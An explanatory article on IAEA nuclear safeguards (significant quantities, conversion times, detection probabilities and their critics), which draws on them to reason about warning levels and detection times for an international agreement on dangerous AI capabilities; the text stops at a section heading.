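# Significant quantities, conversion time and timely detection: the IAEA safeguards model and its use for AI red lines

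## What nuclear safeguards try to detect, and the AI question modelled on them

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The most important promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

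Civil nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same materials, so inspectors have to verify that permitted material has stayed in permitted use, not just look for forbidden objects. They also have to detect a loss early enough for other governments to act on it. An agreement that banned a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capability would face a similar difficulty, because a developer could lawfully develop systems just below the forbidden level.

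### The objective in paragraph 28

The NPT does not spell out how inspections should work. A committee of nearly 50 IAEA member states worked out these rules over 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The committee wrote a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The template is not binding by itself, but each state uses it to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA.

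Paragraph 28 of the IAEA template defines the goal of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". A state diverts material when it takes it out of peaceful use, either to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown".

Carlson and colleagues point out that the phrase about unknown purposes spares the IAEA from having to prove that missing material went into a weapon, which it usually could not do in practice. Inspectors are very unlikely to catch anyone in the act, but they can find an anomaly, such as a shortfall in a plant's accounts. A state that cannot explain the anomaly may have to answer to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

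Bookkeeping is therefore the main method. For each defined area of a plant, inspectors check the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a physical inventory at the end of the period. The difference is the material unaccounted for. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA's formal technical conclusion for the area is this figure, with its limits of accuracy. Seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, help cover the time between inventories.

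Deterrence is harder to define. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) acknowledges that the agency cannot physically stop a breach. It can report one to the Board, the Board can report to the United Nations Security Council, and other governments decide what follows. A state that expects no penalty may have little reason to fear detection. The IAEA therefore aimed only to make the risk of detection high enough that a state determined to acquire nuclear weapons would prefer another route, such as leaving the NPT openly on three months' notice.

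### Material categories

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is called low-enriched uranium and is the usual fuel of power reactors; at 20 per cent and above it is called highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. Obtaining the plutonium requires separating it from the rest of the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

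The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sorts these materials by how much work remains before they could be used in an explosive. Direct-use material needs neither further enrichment nor transmutation (the change of one isotope into another in a reactor), while indirect-use material needs one or the other. The glossary further divides direct-use material into irradiated material, which contains substantial amounts of fission products and would take longer to convert, and unirradiated material, which does not contain substantial amounts of them.

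| Category | Examples | Main step still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | Separated plutonium, fresh highly enriched uranium, uranium-233 (which reactors make from thorium) | Neither enrichment nor reprocessing |
| Irradiated direct-use | Plutonium in spent fuel | Reprocessing |
| Indirect-use | Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, thorium | Enrichment, or irradiation and then reprocessing |

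The lines between the categories are partly conventional, because inspectors need a definite boundary even where the physical property varies smoothly. Uranium enriched to 19 per cent differs very little as a material from uranium enriched to 21 per cent, yet the first counts as indirect-use material and the second as direct-use.

The categories rank materials by conversion time, the time needed to turn a material into the metal components of a nuclear device. The IAEA's estimates run from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium, and inspectors more often check the materials that can be converted faster. Paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153 calls for concentrating effort on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which weapons could readily be made.

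### Declared material and undeclared production

The IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for purposes unknown. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) describes it as the use of the material for a forbidden purpose. The IAEA's definition is more helpful to an inspector because removal happens before any weapon exists, which leaves time to find the breach. A state might remove a significant quantity all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over an accounting period (protracted diversion).

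Both kinds of diversion start from material that the state has declared. A state might instead produce material that it never declares, either by misusing a declared plant or by using a site unknown to the IAEA. Bookkeeping is much less effective at detecting this, because material that was never recorded does not show up as missing.

The IAEA recognised the gap early but left it largely open for a long time. According to Carlson and colleagues, the reasoning was that inspectors could not detect a wholly secret programme with the methods they then had, that no government would let international inspectors roam its territory looking for hidden plants, and that states with their own intelligence would presumably raise the alarm. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors given exceptional access by the Security Council found that Iraq, an NPT party under comprehensive safeguards, had been developing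 enrichment technology and a weapon design. Earlier inspections of Iraq's declared sites had missed the programme.

Since then the IAEA has tried to judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that adopt it, and 136 states had such a protocol in force by May 2020. Paragraph 28 and the numbers that experts derived from it predate these changes, and they fit the removal of material from a declared stock much better than they fit a secret programme.

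### Four numbers, and their provisional status

Paragraph 28 contains no figures. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, was given the job of supplying them. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group considered the problem for several years and identified four terms, explicit or implied, that needed a number.

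"Significant quantities" became the amount of each material (8 kilograms for plutonium) from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. "Timely" became a detection time, the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The "risk" of detection became a detection probability, the chance that planned inspections reveal a diversion if one has occurred. The fourth number, the false-alarm probability, is the chance of wrongly concluding that a state has broken its agreement, and it does not correspond to any phrase in paragraph 28.

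Sampling illustrates how detection probability works. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, and a state would have to empty ten of them to obtain one significant quantity. An inspector picks containers at random and measures them. The chance that the first is full is 90/100. If it is, the chance that the second is also full is 89/99, and so on. The chance that 20 containers are all full is the product of these fractions, a little under 10 per cent, so the inspector has just over a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. With 25 containers the chance passes 95 per cent. The container numbers are invented, but the IAEA was aiming for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent in 1983, and the example shows why it does not need to measure everything.

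At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, measurement uncertainty was generally around 1 per cent of the material, so an apparent shortfall might be only measurement error. Setting a lower threshold for an alarm detects more real losses but also raises more false alarms against honest operators. The IAEA's ceiling for the false alarm rate was 5 per cent. At that rate, one statistical test a year at each of the roughly 500 facilities where it applied safeguards in 1982 would have produced about 25 false alarms. In practice, the IAEA used the 5 per cent figure only to calculate sample sizes and followed up each anomaly, so the actual false alarm rate was far lower.

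A larger problem was that the IAEA could calculate a detection probability for material accountancy but had no satisfactory way to calculate what seals and cameras added. Since most plants relied on both, nobody could state the overall probability of detection at a typical plant. The IAEA also could not know how a government considering diversion would judge the risk of detection, and deterrence depends on that judgment.

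SAGSI gave its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. Cochran stresses that the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. He disputes several of the values, but the IAEA agrees with him about their status. It wrote that the numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that choosing them also takes policy judgement. The IAEA derived working targets for each plant from these general goals, allowing for measurement accuracy and the burden an operator could reasonably bear. At a few plants processing low-enriched uranium, the working target was as loose as five significant quantities.

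Provisional numbers can last a long time. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives the plutonium figure as 8 kilograms, 45 years after SAGSI proposed it.

### The AI question

Applying the same reasoning to AI requires a few terms. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to what the model can do. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computation, researchers also use effective compute, which adjusts the total for algorithmic improvements. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run, copy or alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. Post-training is any training after the first, general stage, whether to shape the model's behaviour or to add skills. Elicitation means drawing out capabilities that a model already has, through prompting,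 tools, more computation per task or light further training.

Suppose an agreement forbids anyone to develop or hold a model with a certain capability, such as the ability to carry out large cyberattacks unaided. If inspectors test only for that capability, they can detect a prohibited model only after it has been developed. The agreement therefore needs a lower warning level, at which a model remains lawful but is monitored more closely. The range between the warning level and the prohibited level is a buffer zone. The time it takes to cross this zone matters more than its width in capability. The counterpart of the IAEA's conversion time would be the shortest time in which a capable, prepared developer could turn a warning-level model into a prohibited one.

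How far below the prohibited level must the warning level lie for inspectors to find a breach before it is complete?

If *C* is the AI conversion time and *D* is the detection time, inspectors can discover a breach before it is complete only if *D* < *C*. Stopping the breach also takes a response time *R*, the time between detecting it and acting effectively against it, so it requires *D* + *R* < *C*. To take purely illustrative figures, if inspectors test a model every three months and need a month to analyse the results, a breach that begins just after a test could go undetected for four months. A warning level with a conversion time of six months would then leave two months for a response, while one with a conversion time of three months would not even ensure that the breach was detected before it was complete. Lowering the warning level lengthens *C* but brings more harmless models under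 close monitoring.

SAGSI's other numbers also have rough counterparts for AI. Someone would have to decide what amount of capability is significant, how often a test may miss it, and how often a test may wrongly flag a permitted model. The distinction between declared and undeclared activity carries over less neatly. A registered developer who secretly pushes a monitored model across the buffer zone resembles a state that diverts declared material, and a hidden training run resembles undeclared production. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stolen or secretly transferred model produces no shortfall in an inventory. If a developer published the weights of a warning-level model, nobody would need to steal them, and inspectors would not know who had begun work on the remaining step, or when.

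## Significant quantity: how much material counts

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is not the amount in a bomb or the minimum needed to make one. The IAEA uses the SQ to decide how large a loss its inspections must be able to detect. At each facility, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during the accounting period, and that the facility has not produced or separated undeclared direct-use material.

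| Material | One SQ | What inspectors count |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | All the plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The isotope alone |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg | The uranium-235 in it |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg | The uranium-235 in it |
| – as natural uranium | 10 t | All the uranium |
| – as depleted uranium | 20 t | All the uranium |
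| Thorium | 20 t | All the thorium |

Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has removed some of the uranium-235. The exclusion in the first row covers the plutonium used as a heat source in radioisotope generators.

### Converting kilograms into SQs

For enriched uranium, one SQ is a fixed amount of uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment. If *S* is the SQ in kilograms of uranium-235 and *e* is the enrichment as a fraction, one SQ is *S*/*e* kilograms of uranium. At 4 per cent, a common enrichment for power-reactor fuel, *S* is 75, so one SQ is 75/0.04 = 1,875 kilograms of uranium. Just below 20 per cent, it is about 375 kilograms.

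At 20 per cent, the uranium counts as highly enriched, so *S* drops from 75 to 25 and one SQ is 125 kilograms of uranium. A 375-kilogram store would go from about one SQ to three if its enrichment rose from 19.9 to 20 per cent. The natural uranium figure is approximate, since ten tonnes at 0.71 per cent contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, not 75.

Even governments can get the conversion wrong. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) gives an example in which the White House wrote that the United States had removed more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from other countries, enough for 16 nuclear bombs, which is 400 divided by 25. But the 25 kilograms refers to uranium-235, and some of the material was Soviet-made fuel enriched to only 30 or 40 per cent. If the enrichment averaged 36 per cent, the 400 kilograms would contain 144 kilograms of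 uranium-235, a little under six SQs.

Dalnoki-Veress and his co-authors prefer another IAEA unit, the effective kilogram, which multiplies the weight of uranium by the square of its enrichment. This gives about 52 effective kilograms, or roughly two SQs if one divides by 25 again. The enrichment is squared because less enriched uranium is much harder to use in a weapon. However, the IAEA defines the SQ by contained uranium-235, so the material still amounts to just under six SQs.

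### Where the values came from

The direct-use values come from a United Nations document of October 1967 on the effects of nuclear weapons, which the IAEA cites as the source of its "threshold amounts" for a single device: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, the nuclear-weapon states supplied the underlying information in the mid-1960s. The IAEA had no weapons expertise of its own and relied on their advice.

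The threshold amounts assumed nearly pure material, such as plutonium with more than 95 per cent plutonium-239. Civil plants handle plutonium and uranium of many compositions, so to cover them all the IAEA kept the same weights but applied them to less pure material as well. Eight kilograms of plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel counts as one SQ, just like 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. For uranium-235, 25 kilograms is one SQ whether it is contained in 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent or in 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent.

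The SQ is a single planning figure that is easy to confuse with a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. Unlike a critical mass, the SQ does not vary with those conditions. It also includes material that a state would lose as scrap and residues when turning a compound into metal and shaping the metal. The state would therefore have to divert more than it ended up with. Including the losses makes sense because inspectors are looking for the amount that leaves the store.

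According to the IAEA's 1983 account, the threshold amounts are larger than the minimum critical mass for this reason. One published critical mass for highly enriched uranium matches the 25-kilogram SQ almost exactly. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues call this a coincidence. They know that the experts who recommended the figure allowed for processing losses, but have seen no further discussion of what device the experts had in mind.

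### Why the figure for low-enriched uranium is three times higher

Enriching indirect-use uranium for a weapon leaves some of the uranium-235 behind in the depleted uranium, so it makes sense for the SQ to be larger when a state starts from less enriched material.

These losses do not seem to explain the whole factor of three. If a plant takes in natural uranium at 0.71 per cent uranium-235 and discards depleted uranium at 0.3 per cent, a little under three-fifths of the uranium-235 ends up in the enriched product. An input containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 would therefore yield about 43 kilograms, well above 25. A plant that started with uranium enriched to 4 per cent would lose a smaller share.

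The IAEA's 1983 account does not derive the factor, but its argument for loose inspection goals at plants handling low-enriched uranium may explain the extra margin. It argues that anyone who diverted such uranium would still need a reactor or an enrichment plant, where inspectors would have further chances to discover the breach. If this was the reasoning, the 75-kilogram figure reflects both how much uranium a weapon would need and how much warning the IAEA expected to have.

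### The case for an eightfold cut

Thomas Cochran, the critic of the IAEA's detection times, had already called publicly for lower SQs in August 1994, when he and Christopher Paine wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. Both were at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) proposed 1 kilogram for plutonium and for uranium-233, and 3 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, each about an eighth of the IAEA's value.

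Cochran and Paine argued that the existing figures were too high even for a first, unsophisticated device made by a state with no nuclear weapons, and even after allowing for losses. The IAEA had acknowledged in 1983 that the nuclear-weapon states could manage with less, but had excluded their techniques as special cases. Cochran and Paine replied that these techniques were more than forty years old and that much of the information had since become public. Safeguards also applied to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany, so the IAEA could not assume that the state it was inspecting was inexperienced.

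The US Department of Energy had given them some support earlier in 1994 by declassifying a statement that, hypothetically, 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one nuclear explosive device. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this nearly confirmed that the plutonium SQ was too high. The Office added that the statement did not recommend an SQ of 4 kilograms, because the SQ includes processing losses. The department made no such statement about uranium-235.

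Cochran and Paine also disagreed with the IAEA about how to use such an estimate. They wanted the threshold at any one place to be well below the amount needed for a weapon, because a state might take material from several places. They thought the allowance for losses was imprudent, because a state could recover much of the lost material. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that much of it was recoverable.

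They also pointed out that American rules were stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants, applies its tightest security and accounting rules to 2 kilograms or more of plutonium or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235. This comparison is less persuasive, because American rules also have to protect against theft. The IAEA noted in 1983 that a country guarding its own material may treat a small amount as significant for reasons, such as the toxicity of plutonium, that have little to do with whether a government could build a bomb.

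Cochran and Paine use a hypothetical example to show the effect of a lower SQ. A small fuel plant handles about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kilograms appears to stay behind in its equipment. If the operator can measure this residue only to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year and approaches the present SQ of 8 kilograms after about five years. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed the SQ within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a full clean-out four years earlier.

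### Replies to the objection

One reply is that nobody meant the SQ to be a minimum. The Office of Technology Assessment and Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) both make this point, and Moore also rejects the common description of the SQ as the approximate amount in a bomb. Cochran and Paine did describe it as a minimum, so part of their criticism was of a claim the IAEA had not made. But the IAEA had encouraged this reading by giving the SQs for direct-use material the same weights as its threshold amounts, which it defined as roughly what a single device requires.

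The IAEA's defenders also say that the SQ refers to a state's first device, which would presumably use more material than an experienced weapon state needs. Cochran and Paine quote a 1992 IAEA paper by Thomas Shea that makes this argument. It could justify a plutonium figure above 4 kilograms, since the American statement did not specify who would be building the device, but it does not show that the figure should be 8. It also does not rebut Cochran and Paine's claim that the values were too high for a first device as well.

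The wording of the definition further weakens the reply. The IAEA set the SQ at the point where a device "cannot be excluded", which is a cautious standard. By that standard, 8 kilograms is too high if some beginners could succeed with less, even if most would need more. The IAEA was more cautious in its Safeguards Criteria, the rules it developed between 1988 and 1995 for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant. It explains that these rules are based on the assumption that any state may already have the means to convert diverted material for use in a weapon, whatever is known about that state. It is hard to see why the IAEA should assume the worst about a state's preparations but not about its technical skill.

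The objection about cost is more substantial, although its supporters disagree about where the cost would come from. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would mean inspecting about twice as often. The Office of Technology Assessment says a lower SQ would mostly mean more measurements per visit, because the frequency of visits depends on the IAEA's timeliness goals. It makes an exception for sites that now hold less than one SQ but would hold more than one under the new definition.

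The Office of Technology Assessment seems to be right about most facilities. Lowering the IAEA's threshold from 8 kilograms to 4 does not halve the time a state needs to convert plutonium. Moore's estimate would fit a plant that material can leave only at a steady rate, so that half the amount takes half the time to accumulate.

In the earlier example of a store with 100 containers, one SQ filled ten containers, and inspectors had to measure 20 for a 90 per cent chance of detection. If the SQ were halved, the state would need to empty only five containers, and inspectors would have to measure 37 for the same chance. If the SQ fell to an eighth, the state would need to empty only two, and inspectors would have to measure 69, about three and a half times as many as at the current SQ.

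Lowering the SQ would hardly change some inspections. The IAEA explained in 1983 that inspectors at a typical research reactor count the fuel assemblies and aim to notice if even one is missing. One assembly normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, far less than even the 3 kilograms that Cochran and Paine proposed. The extra burden would fall mainly on stores where inspectors take samples and on plants that handle powders and liquids, where measurement error can already hide the loss of one SQ.

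At such plants, more inspectors might not be enough. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the IAEA might have to announce more often that it could not rule out a diversion, even when nobody had taken any material. It also doubted that lowering the SQ was the best use of new money, because most of the extra work would be at declared sites in the states with the largest nuclear programmes. Iraq had shown that the greater danger might come from undeclared sites.

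The IAEA's verification budget has remained tight. According to teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the budget rose only from about $70 million to $160 million. The same slides still call the IAEA's SQs "overly generous".

Cost is a good reason for the IAEA to hesitate before adopting Cochran and Paine's figures as inspection goals, but it doesn't affect whether 8 kilograms is a sound estimate of what a state would need. The IAEA could have lowered the SQ and kept looser working targets for individual plants, as it already did at some plants handling low-enriched uranium. But it would then have missed its official goal at many more plants, and governments might have lost confidence in safeguards as a whole.

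The IAEA did respond to one concern, that a state could collect small amounts of material from many plants, without changing the SQ. In 1983 it had dismissed this idea as unattractive and very hypothetical. By 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment reports, it was aiming to detect the loss of one SQ from all of a state's facilities taken together. It also increased inspections from one to four a year at sites with less than one SQ of direct-use material, if such sites in a state together held more than half an SQ.

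### A convention informed by physics

Physics explains why the SQ for plutonium is measured in kilograms rather than grams or tonnes, and why the SQ for natural uranium is over a thousand times larger. But the exact figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium is partly a convention, like the 20 per cent boundary. An AI agreement might also have to set a threshold partly by convention, before experts agree on exactly where the danger begins.

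Once many parties have planned around such a number, changing it is difficult even if everyone accepts that it is imperfect. The IAEA now uses the SQ in its inspection goals and in its definitions of an acquisition path and of abrupt and protracted diversion. A new value would alter all of these and the sampling plans based on them. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find the criticism by Cochran and Paine convincing, at least in some contexts. They still use the SQ because governments have agreed on it as the standard and because it lets people compare stocks of material without first settling how skilled a particular bomb-maker would be.

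In 1990 Blix asked the nuclear-weapon states whether the definitions needed revising, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment he received no reply, so the SQ's stability is weak evidence that it is right. Moore expects any change to be politically contentious among the IAEA's member states because of the cost, but still wants the IAEA to keep reassessing the risk that a state could divert enough material for a weapon without detection.

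## Conversion time: how long material takes to become weapon components

Eight kilograms of plutonium is one SQ in any form, but a state could make weapon components much sooner from plutonium metal than from spent fuel. The IAEA therefore gives each form of nuclear material a conversion time, which its 2022 glossary defines as the time required to turn the material into "the metallic components of a nuclear explosive device".

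| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same three, unirradiated, as pure compounds, in mixed-oxide fuel or in scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same three in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 (including natural and depleted uranium), thorium | 3 to 12 months |

Mixed-oxide fuel is reactor fuel that blends plutonium oxide with uranium oxide.

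Conversion time grows with the number of steps that remain. A state that already has metal needs only to shape it, while a state that has an oxide or another compound must first turn it into metal. The materials in the last two rows need reprocessing or enrichment before they can be turned into metal.

The glossary gives no calculation behind these figures. In 1983 the IAEA called its conversion times, which it had adopted on SAGSI's advice, "obviously rough approximations". Its estimate for natural and low-enriched uranium was then about one year. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives three to twelve months, and the 2022 edition repeats all the times from 2001.

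### Assumptions and exclusions

In its estimates, the IAEA assumes that all the necessary conversion and manufacturing plants exist and that the state has tested its processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material. It also assumes that the state has made, assembled and tested the device's non-nuclear components.

Conversion time also excludes moving the material to the conversion plant, assembling the device and anything after that. A fully prepared state with 8 kilograms of plutonium metal could therefore have finished components seven to ten days after the metal reached its plant, but it would not yet have a weapon. The conversion time would be the same for a state that had prepared nothing, even though that state might be years away from a weapon.

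The preparation left out of these conversion times can take longer than the conversion itself. Cochran cites a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, which estimated that a small, hastily built reprocessing plant could be running four to six months after construction began and would produce its first plutonium about a week later. Sandia, another American laboratory, estimated that preparation would take about eight months. A state that had spent fuel but no reprocessing plant would have to add one of these periods to most of the one to three months in the table.

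The IAEA's 2001 glossary listed the assumptions under detection time, and only for states where the agency had not yet concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. For other states, the agency could accept a longer detection time. The 2022 glossary made the assumptions part of the definition of conversion time, with no exception for any state. The IAEA gives its glossary no legal status, so the new wording did not change any state's obligations. But it makes clear that conversion time is a hypothetical figure, and that any allowance for a particular state has to be made separately.

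### Why the time depends on the material

Inspectors can weigh a container and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside it, but they have no comparable way to determine what a government plans to do with it. The IAEA said in 1983 that it had neither the authority nor the means to evaluate states' future nuclear intentions. Intentions can also change quickly, for example after a coup or a war, whereas a state needs time to produce a stock of plutonium.

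A scale based on material also lets the IAEA treat states alike. It would be hard for an international body to set a conversion time of ten days for one state's plutonium and a year for the same material in another state because it trusted the second state more. The IAEA lists the requirement not to discriminate between states among the limits on its work.

The IAEA follows the same principle when it analyses acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. In one of its examples, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. Analysts assess whether this path is technically plausible for the state, without judging whether the government intends to follow it. Unlike conversion time, their assessment takes the state's technical capabilities into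 account.

Conversion time depends on the material, so a state can shorten it lawfully. The NPT does not forbid reprocessing under safeguards, and a state that reprocesses its spent fuel in an inspected plant reduces the conversion time of its plutonium from 1–3 months to 1–3 weeks.

### Three states with the same uranium

Suppose three states each hold 1,875 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which is one SQ. One has no enrichment plant, one has a declared plant under safeguards, and one has a plant hidden from the IAEA. The conversion time is three to twelve months in all three cases.

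The conversion time is almost certainly too short for a state with no enrichment plant. Such a state would have to build a plant before it could start enriching, or else irradiate the uranium in a reactor and build a plant to reprocess it. Conversion time leaves out this construction, which might be the longest part of the project and the easiest for other governments to notice.

The IAEA's estimate of conversion time may be too long for a state with a declared enrichment plant. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, of Princeton University, studied a large commercial plant that uses centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that now do most of the world's enrichment. The plant could make 17 SQs of weapon-usable uranium a month, or about one every two days, if its operator reconfigured one-eighth of the capacity and used ten days' stock of low-enriched uranium plus what the rest of the plant continued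 to produce. The state would still have to turn the weapon-usable uranium into metal components, which takes one to three weeks according to the IAEA's table. The whole process could take less than a month, not counting the time needed to reconfigure the plant.

But inspectors also have access to a declared plant. Goldston and colleagues argue that instruments left running there could detect the change quickly. Cochran quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller, who considers the sampling of dust particles inside such plants, a standard method since the mid-1990s, a significant deterrent to secretly producing highly enriched uranium there. Conversion time measures only how long the work takes and doesn't account for how visible it would be.

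The state with a hidden plant comes closest to the IAEA's assumptions, but these include only that the plant exists, not how large it is. Enrichment time is roughly the amount of enrichment work divided by the plant's capacity, so if one plant needed twelve months to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, a plant four times as large would need three. The amount of work depends on the starting material. In one of Cochran's examples, starting with uranium enriched to 4 per cent instead of natural uranium reduces the work by about two-thirds, yet the IAEA gives both materials the same range of three to twelve months. That range therefore reflects an unstated judgement about the plant as well as the properties of the material.

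If two states declare the same uranium and no enrichment plant, an inspector who checks only declared sites cannot tell whether one of them has a hidden plant. If the IAEA allowed more time for detection wherever it knew of no plant, it would also allow that extra time for a state that had successfully hidden one.

### Cochran's assessment

Cochran's 2005 paper compared the IAEA's times with historical and technical evidence. He accepted the figure for metal because it agreed with his reading of the American wartime programme. In 1945 plants at Oak Ridge produced highly enriched uranium and sent it in batches to Los Alamos, which made it into components for the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran estimates that Oak Ridge had probably not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July. Shipment took about two days, and the last finished components left for the Pacific on the morning of 26 July. If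 so, Los Alamos made the last of them in nine days or less.

This is useful evidence because it matches the IAEA's assumptions unusually well. Los Alamos already had its workshops and had assembled and tested the non-nuclear components before the last of the uranium arrived. But the nine days cover only a few components, since the laboratory had been receiving uranium for about a year. Cochran notes that the bomb used more than one SQ, so a state working with a single SQ would have fewer components to make. The episode also involved only uranium, while the IAEA gives plutonium metal the same conversion time.

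Cochran considered one week reasonable for unirradiated compounds and mixtures, but three weeks "unnecessarily generous". He thought turning a compound into metal added little time, so he recommended the same seven to ten days as for metal. His argument is strongest for pure compounds. The IAEA notes that these tend towards the lower end of its range anyway, while mixtures and scrap tend towards the upper end, and Cochran does not show that a state could process impure scrap as quickly. But if inspectors set a single deadline for the whole category, it has to be short enough for the material that can be converted fastest.

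Cochran accepted one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, unless the state had a declared reprocessing plant. At a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the measurement uncertainty would be between half an SQ and one SQ of plutonium annually. He concluded that a state could take separated plutonium from such a plant with little risk of detection, so the conversion time for its spent fuel should be the same as for unirradiated compounds. However, the IAEA already applies that shorter time to separated plutonium. Cochran's example gives good reason to worry about reprocessing plants, but it does not show that the estimate for spent fuel is wrong.

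His criticism of the estimate for low-enriched uranium is more convincing. He called the three-month end of the range adequate and the twelve-month end too long, because a state might have a small hidden plant or convert a declared one. But he recommended a range of "weeks to months", which starts below three months, so he seems to have doubted the lower end as well. The calculation by Goldston and colleagues also supports a shorter estimate for a large declared plant.

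Changes in technology may explain part of this disagreement. When SAGSI proposed its numbers in 1977, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. According to Miller, a diffusion plant typically takes months to reach full production after changing what it makes, while a centrifuge plant takes hours. An estimate of about a year would have been easier to defend when diffusion plants were the main concern. The IAEA does not say whether this was its reasoning.

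### Replies, and the case for assuming the worst

The IAEA kept its conversion times in 2022 without discussing Cochran's figures. Twenty years after his paper, slides by Nuclear Policy 101 still show the two lists side by side. The IAEA did present its times as approximations, and its earlier argument that there are further chances to detect a diversion of low-enriched uranium still applies. That may justify checking such uranium less often, but it does not make twelve months a better estimate of how long a prepared state would need to convert it.

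The IAEA uses conversion times to set inspection deadlines of one month, three months and one year, which it calls timeliness goals. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, considers these goals clear but says that they cover hundreds of facilities where the risk is very low, and that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet them everywhere. Tightening the deadlines to match Cochran's shorter conversion times would add to this burden.

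Both criticisms concern the drawbacks of planning for a violator that is already prepared. Suppose that a state needs a time *P* to finish its preparations and a conversion time *C* to make the components. After diverting the material, it needs *P* + *C* if it still has to prepare, but only *C* if it prepared beforehand. The IAEA plans for the shorter time, as though *P* were zero.

This is a sensible choice because a state can do much of the preparation without touching safeguarded material. It can build workshops, practise with substitute materials and make the non-nuclear components, and accountancy would reveal none of this. If inspectors assumed that *P* was a year but the state had already finished preparing, they could discover the diversion long after the components were complete. Assuming that *P* was zero when the state needed a year would make them inspect more often than necessary,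 but they would still find the diversion in time.

Even so, a government that no longer cared about discovery might convert material faster than the IAEA estimates. In 2001 the agency described a diverter that chose its steps for a high probability of success and "minimal risk of discovery". Cochran also notes that substantially lower SQs could change the conversion times, since a state would have less material to process. The upper ends of the ranges are even less cautious, because they allow for materials that take longer to convert, or smaller plants, than a violator might have.

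Conversion time understates how long an unprepared state would need to build a bomb. A country with 8 kilograms of plutonium metal can't be said to be ten days from a bomb unless it is known to have a workshop and a tested design. The IAEA itself warned in 1983 of a "significant technological distance" between having weapon-usable material and being able to build and detonate a device.

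## Timeliness goals: from conversion time to inspection schedules

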